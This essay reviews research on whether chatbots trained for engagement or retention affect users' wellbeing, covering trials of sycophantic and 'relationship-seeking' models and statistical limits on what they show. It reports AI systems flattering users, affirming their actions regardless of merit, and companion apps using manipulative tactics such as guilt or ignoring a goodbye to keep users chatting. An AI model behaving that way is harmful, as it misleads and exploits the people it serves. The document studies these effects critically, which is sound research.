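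In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less, and some people felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI later planned to retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, when about 0.1% of users, or perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day, according to Fortune (2026). If OpenAI had randomly assigned these users to lose it on different dates, a month or two apart, surveys could have measured how the loss affected them. But like switching off a ranking on X, this would not have measured the effect of starting to use it, because people may be miserable after losing a chatbot even if it was bad for them.

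### Stated targets and the replies of critics

OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company looks at whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Kleinberg and colleagues' model of feeds gives this argument some support. In the model, people stay away from a platform they expect to leave them worse off, so a return visit is better evidence of benefit than a long session. The argument fails if people misjudge how a chatbot affects them, or if using it makes them want to use it more.

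Two months after GPT-5's release, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can want both healthy engagement and more daily users, but growth in daily users is much easier to measure.

Meta has been more direct about the goal for its companion characters, which Nie and colleagues define as increasing the "breadth" and "depth" of engagement. Breadth is the share of days on which the average user is active, and depth is how much active users do. But the main reward in training came from paid annotators, who judged which of two replies was more engaging. Models that predicted whether a real user would continue the conversation or press thumbs-up only helped select training examples. Researchers studying "retention-trained" chatbots therefore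 need to ask both what the reward measures and what the company measures when deciding which version to release.

Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". *Position* argues that rewarding the next reply favours agreement and reassurance, even when disagreement or ending the conversation would serve the user better. It also says companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes, which are hard to turn into a training signal.

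OpenAI has accepted part of this criticism. It acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and promised to treat problems with personality and behaviour as reasons to block a launch. Its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, argued that no single default personality could suit 500 million weekly users, and by October 2025 users could choose among several. Whether this helps depends on what they choose, which one of the experiments below tested.

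### Changing the replies while the training stays the same

Several randomised trials give people different versions of one chatbot without retraining it for a new optimisation target. These trials can show whether a type of reply affects users, regardless of why a real product replies that way.

#### Friendlier and colder versions

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these trials to use a full set of mental health questionnaires, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions that were more or less "relationship-seeking", numbered from −1 to +1, with the ordinary model at 0. The versions ranged from cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and showed interest in the user as a friend might.

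They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed personal or political topics and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two cold ones.

| Outcome | Difference (95% range) |
|---|---|
| Mood just after a conversation | +2.5 points out of 100 (1.4 to 3.7) |
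| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points out of 100 (3.2 to 8.5) |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, general wellbeing) | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health (loneliness, social connections) | +0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |

Sadness when conversations ended also rose by 6 points. The friendlier versions evidently made people feel a little better at the time and more attached, but their mental health was no different after a month. This result excludes an average change in emotional health of more than about 0.05 SD, but only for a small dose of 21 sessions, or at most about three and a half hours in total.

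The trial also suggests that short tests can overstate a chatbot's lasting appeal. People rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Meta's A/B tests lasted seven days, so if its users respond similarly, those tests would mostly measure the early appeal.

Kirk and colleagues argue that "wanting" can increase without "liking", as it does in addiction. They classify 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because their sadness at parting rose while their enjoyment fell. That percentage isn't alarming by itself, because about a quarter of people would fall into that category by chance if both trends were random noise. Sadness also rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. The comparison between randomised groups is better evidence, and it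 shows that the relationship-seeking versions produced about one extra case for every 23 people.

Topic mattered slightly more than personality for mental health. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than those who discussed politics (0.01 to 0.11). This may not mean that personal conversations did harm, since the personal group was no worse off than a separate group who had only one session, while the political group was better off than that group. But Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the month-long and one-session studies, so that comparison is weaker.

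#### Sycophantic and neutral versions

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o. After eight rounds with a sycophantic version, people rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who had talked to a non-sycophantic version. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or make amends, and 13% more willing to use the model again. Cheng and colleagues' 2026 paper in *Science* covers three experiments with a total of 2,405 people and reports that, across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

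"Dependence" here means trust and an intention to return after one conversation. The live experiment did not measure wellbeing, and its comparison group did not get a neutral chatbot. The researchers told that group's chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference between the groups therefore combines the effect of flattery with the effect of being criticised.

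A later trial by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) fixed this. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* compared sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o, and included a group with no chatbot. The 1,364 US participants in the main trial had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal dilemmas, topics the team chose because blind agreement could do harm.

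People who used the sycophantic version became less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used the neutral one, by 0.20 SD (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend less time with others. They became nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that makes people feel understood without effort raises the standard by which they judge their friends. The data fit this explanation, but nobody randomised how understood people felt, so it remains a hypothesis.

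The trial found no difference in emotional wellbeing between the three versions. With about 340 people per group, a simple comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.21 SD, so it could easily miss an effect of 0.05 or 0.10 SD. Social satisfaction was one of many outcomes, and the team had registered it as exploratory, so that result should be replicated before anyone bases a policy on it.

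In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic version did not make people blame the other person in a conflict any more than one with the neutral version did. This suggests that some of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiment came from people being told off, though the two teams asked different questions.

Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people try all three versions without labels and asked which one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version was the choice of 54.6%. These people tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. If users are offered several personalities, most may therefore end up with the sycophantic one.

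#### Replies to people who say goodbye

Evidence from commercial companion apps reflects real products more closely but is less like a controlled trial. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) used a language model to pose as a user, chat briefly with an app and then say it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each of six apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. They sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, such as implying that the chatbot would suffer if abandoned, pressing the user with questions, and ignoring the goodbye.

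A retention target could produce such replies, but the model may instead have learned them from fiction, or the person who wrote the character may have made it clingy. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to run the same characters on models with different targets. This audit also can't show how the replies affect people, because no person received them.

### Changing how people use a chatbot

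In a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

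The differences were tiny. People assigned to personal topics ended up 0.03 points (about 0.04 SD) lonelier than those with open-ended ones, apparently on the study's four-point scale. They were also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Users of the engaging voice were 0.03 points less lonely than users of text.

Even these figures are hard to interpret, because the analysis adjusts for how long each person used the chatbot. The engaging voice raised average use from 4.35 to 6.16 minutes a day, so adjusting for time removes part of its effect. Loneliness rose by 0.03 points with daily use. If each extra minute causes that rise, the additional 1.8 minutes would add about 0.05 points and more than cancel the benefit of the voice. But time probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because people who are becoming lonelier may talk to a chatbot for longer.

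The trial is better known for finding that its heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable at the end, even after adjusting for how they started. The MIT Media Lab says that such correlations are not causal. Loneliness also fell slightly on average during the month, but every participant had a chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show whether something else, such as the season, could be responsible.

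*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year, far longer than any of the trials, and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people spent less time with others. But only 439 of the 1,182 people who took the first survey answered the second, and participants chose whether to keep using the app. Someone whose friendships are falling apart has more reason to keep using it. The researchers corrected statistically for dropout, but this doesn't remove the bias from people choosing whether to continue.

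The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much as talking to a stranger. Daily texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly assigned person, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. In a six-week study, students given a companion designed for wellness reported better wellbeing than students who were not given one.

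Like the studies that paid people to leave Facebook, these studies measure the effect of access to a whole product. A companion chatbot could be better for wellbeing than an evening of YouTube but worse than the same chatbot trained on a different target.

### The comparison nobody has published

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial that randomly assigns people to matched models trained on different targets and measures their wellbeing over several weeks. The table summarises the closest studies.

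| Study | Only the target varied | Users | Duration | Outcomes for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Yes | Simulated | One or two turns | None |
| Chai Research's reward models | Yes | Real | 30 days | Retention, conversation length |
| Nie and colleagues, successive versions | No | Real | 7 days | Days active, amount of use |
| Kirk and colleagues | No | Real | 4 weeks | Emotional and social health |
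| Ibrahim and colleagues | No | Real | 3 weeks | Mood, social satisfaction |
| Fang and colleagues | No | Real | 4 weeks | Loneliness, dependence |

Chai's test of different reward models for picking replies needed only a questionnaire to measure effects on user wellbeing. Meta could run a better test. It usually tests each version on about 10% of its traffic, and seven of the eight models it released after launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. These gains can't be attributed to the optimisation target, because successive versions differed in many ways, including new training data and the ability to send pictures. But Meta also compared copies of one model that differed in a single training choice, which is the method needed for the missing trial of how optimisation targets affect wellbeing.

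Detecting a difference of 0.05 SD would again take about 6,300 survey answers per group, a small number for a product with millions of users. But the test would have to last much longer than seven days, because questionnaires such as the WHO-5 cover the previous two weeks and the appeal of a friendly chatbot changes over a month.

Comparing two commercial models wouldn't isolate the effect of training on approval. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) randomly assigned people to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and independently randomised whether the model received ordinary or more sycophantic instructions. This design can show whether the effect of the instructions depends on the model. But the two models differ in far more than how OpenAI used approval to train them, and the conversations lasted at most four minutes.

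### Why the two halves don't multiply

In the meantime, it is tempting to combine the two sets of studies:

effect of target = change in replies × effect of those replies on wellbeing

If a retention target raised a chatbot's share of sycophantic replies by 10 percentage points, and going from no sycophantic replies to all sycophantic replies lowered wellbeing by 0.20 SD, the target would lower users' wellbeing by 0.02 SD. This estimate holds only if the replies in the wellbeing study are the kind that training on retention produces and reach a similar mix of people.

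Williams and colleagues' result shows how inaccurate it can be to multiply a target's average effect on replies by the average effect of those replies on wellbeing. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and a target makes half of their replies harmful while everyone else's stay the same. Harmful replies then rise by 1 percentage point on average. Suppose a trial also gives a random sample of people only harmful replies. The vulnerable 2% lose 1 SD of wellbeing and the rest lose nothing, for an average loss of 0.02 SD. Multiplying the two averages gives an estimated loss of 0.0002 SD. If harm is proportional to exposure, the vulnerable users actually lose 0.5 SD each, which averages 0.01 SD across all users, 50 times the estimate. The estimate is too low because the additional harmful replies go only to the people they hurt.

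The trials also fixed how often people were meant to talk to the chatbot, which a retention target is meant to change. Kirk and colleagues scheduled a short conversation every weekday, and Ibrahim and colleagues scheduled 12 sessions. If a retention-trained chatbot does harm mainly by keeping people talking late into the night, neither trial could detect that harm. Both trials paid people to take part, so neither could show who would have kept coming back unpaid.

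Doubling a behaviour does not necessarily double its effect. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment peaked at a setting of +0.5 and was lower at +1, apparently because the model's friendliness put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.28. Training for retention would probably move a model to the peak and no further, but the trial's main comparison averages the results at +0.5 and +1.

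Multiplying can exaggerate harm as well. A retention target may also make a chatbot funnier, more useful or better at remembering what matters to someone, and a calculation based only on sycophancy omits those benefits. Retention could also rise without the chatbot becoming better or worse for its users, because using it may change their preferences. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which reports on a 28-day ChatGPT trial, concludes that AI support changes people's preferences even when they did not choose it.

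Detecting an average loss of 0.01 SD, as in the example, would take about 157,000 people per group. If researchers could identify the vulnerable users beforehand, they would need only about 63 per group to detect a loss of 0.5 SD. It would be hard to justify giving those people a chatbot that might exploit them. But if they already use one trained for retention, researchers could offer a random half of them a copy trained without that signal and see whether they feel better.
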